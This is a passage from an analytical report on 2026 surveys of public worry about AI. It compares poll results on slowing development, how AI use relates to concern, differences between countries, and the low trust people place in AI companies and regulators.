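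The polls gave more consistent results on what to do next. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it, and that most were worried about models acting on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

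A Pew survey of 5,273 adults on 12–18 October found that more people worried AI was moving too fast, and that the share who expected it to harm the environment and schools had risen sharply, driven by young adults (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). Amodei and Altman had warned about runaway self-improvement and rogue agents, not about schools or the environment, so their statements probably did not cause those worries. The survey ended five weeks after the executives spoke, too soon to tell whether any effect of their warnings lasted into the winter.

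Another weakness of the September timing as evidence is that the executives spoke soon after OpenAI reported on the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon resigned. Someone who became more worried that month might have been reacting to any of these events or to the campaign adverts about data centres.

### What experiments add

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees a warning. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm by only 6% to 7% of the scale. Warnings can therefore cause worry, although a few headlines have only a small effect.

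Years of headlines might add up to a much larger effect. The effect might also wear off as people get used to the headlines, which would fit the decline in concern on YouGov's extinction question between April 2023 and late 2024. The experiments cannot show which is happening, and repeating them over months would be expensive.

An equally direct test of the rollout would give a chatbot to a random half of a group of people who had never used one, then compare how worried the two halves were. This would measure the effect of personal use, but not the effect of living in a society where employers, schools and strangers use AI too. That wider effect is a large part of what concerns critics of the rollout, but a similar experiment can't test it because nobody can randomly assign AI to half a country.

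### Users worry less, but not about everything

Surveys can at least compare people who use AI with people who don't. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,320 American adults questioned in June and July 2026. The table shows the share who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years:

| AI use in the past month | On the United States | On employment and jobs | On privacy and data security |
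|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| Once to a few times | 40% | 59% | 69% |
| Many times or almost daily | 29% | 57% | 69% |

Heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country. This is the opposite of what one would expect if using the products made people anxious, but people may also avoid AI because they already dislike it. The size of the gap is uncertain too, because the survey included only 253 non-users, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points for that group. In the spring, 46% of non-users and 47% of light users had been negative, compared with 34% of heavy users.

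Heavy use of AI goes with a better opinion of it in general but makes no visible difference to fears about jobs or privacy. Someone who drafts reports with a chatbot every day can see that it is useful and that it does part of their job. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, college graduates used AI most and also worried most about losing work to it (da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*).

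People who use AI more tend to be less negative about it, but young adults are more negative than older adults despite using it more. In the Annenberg survey, 37% of adults under 30 were heavy users, compared with 21% of those 65 and over. In the younger group, 47% expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30% in the older group. Young people have decades of work ahead of them, which could outweigh any reassurance they get from using the tools.

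Knowing more about AI does not clearly reduce worry. In the late 2024 YouGov survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. In an earlier Pew survey, however, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts' optimism may reflect their better understanding of the technology, but it may also reflect the fact that many of them earn their living from it.

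Another advantage of Annenberg's survey is that 1,241 of its respondents had also answered in February and March. Over four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% (95% confidence interval for the rise: 7 to 17 points). The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, which could be due to chance.

People therefore turned against data centres without becoming gloomier about AI. This weakens Amodei's argument that opposition to data centres is largely an outlet for wider worries about AI. Anxiety about AI might still explain why so many people were ready to object, but something more specific, such as electricity bills or news of local disputes, seems to have changed their minds that spring.

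### Differences between countries

Worry about AI varies greatly between countries, even though the leading chatbots and news of their makers' warnings reach much of the world. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covered 25 countries in 2025. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited that June. Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece had similar levels of concern, while people in South Korea and India were more optimistic.

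This ranking does not simply follow the spread of the technology. South Korea is among the most connected countries in the world and has a large technology industry, yet its people worry less than Brazilians or Greeks. This suggests that rapid exposure to new technology is not enough to make a population anxious.

Concern about AI is linked fairly consistently to national wealth. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 37 countries, which found concern especially widespread in high-income ones. Across the countries, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth. GZERO Media describes a June 2026 poll by the research firm Public First that found a growing gap between countries, with fears about white-collar and entry-level jobs especially acute in advanced economies.

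Rich countries generally have more office workers, whose tasks generative AI does best, so their people may have more to lose. These countries also tend to adopt new software early, so comparing countries cannot fully separate the effects of wealth, exposed jobs and fast rollout. None of the three easily explains why South Koreans are less worried than Americans. South Koreans may expect AI to help with problems they already have, or they may have more trust in the companies and officials in charge of it.

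Lippert also notes that awareness of AI has grown worldwide and that concern has grown in some places. Press coverage could have caused both, but so could the products themselves. In the American data, people who have heard more about AI do not necessarily have a worse opinion of it. In the Annenberg survey, 91% of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of non-users, and the heavy users were more positive about it.

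### Trust in companies and government

A fast rollout is more alarming to people who distrust those in charge of it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. This lower confidence in the government helps explain why the promise of future rules has not reassured people much.

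Gallup's figures suggest that worry about AI tends to rise when trust in businesses to use it responsibly falls. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell, while trust gradually rose. In 2026 both trends reversed, and trust fell from 31% to 27%. The change was greatest among adults under 30, whose trust fell from 30% to 20% in one year while the share seeing more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%.

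Distrust might have caused the worry, or both answers might express the same low opinion of AI. A survey that followed the same people over time could show which changed first. Nathaniel Persily described a long-standing suspicion of technology companies, which gives some reason to think distrust came first for many people.

Speed probably matters in its own right to some people. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. But people who say AI is moving "too quickly" may mean that they have no time to retrain for another job, that nobody has checked whether the models are safe, or that they would rather not have the products at all.

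The public already wanted the slowdown that some AI executives called for, and few people trusted those executives. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had little, and 3% trusted them a lot. Such low trust makes it unlikely that people worry about AI mainly because executives told them to, though the same warning may be more persuasive coming from a researcher who has just resigned.
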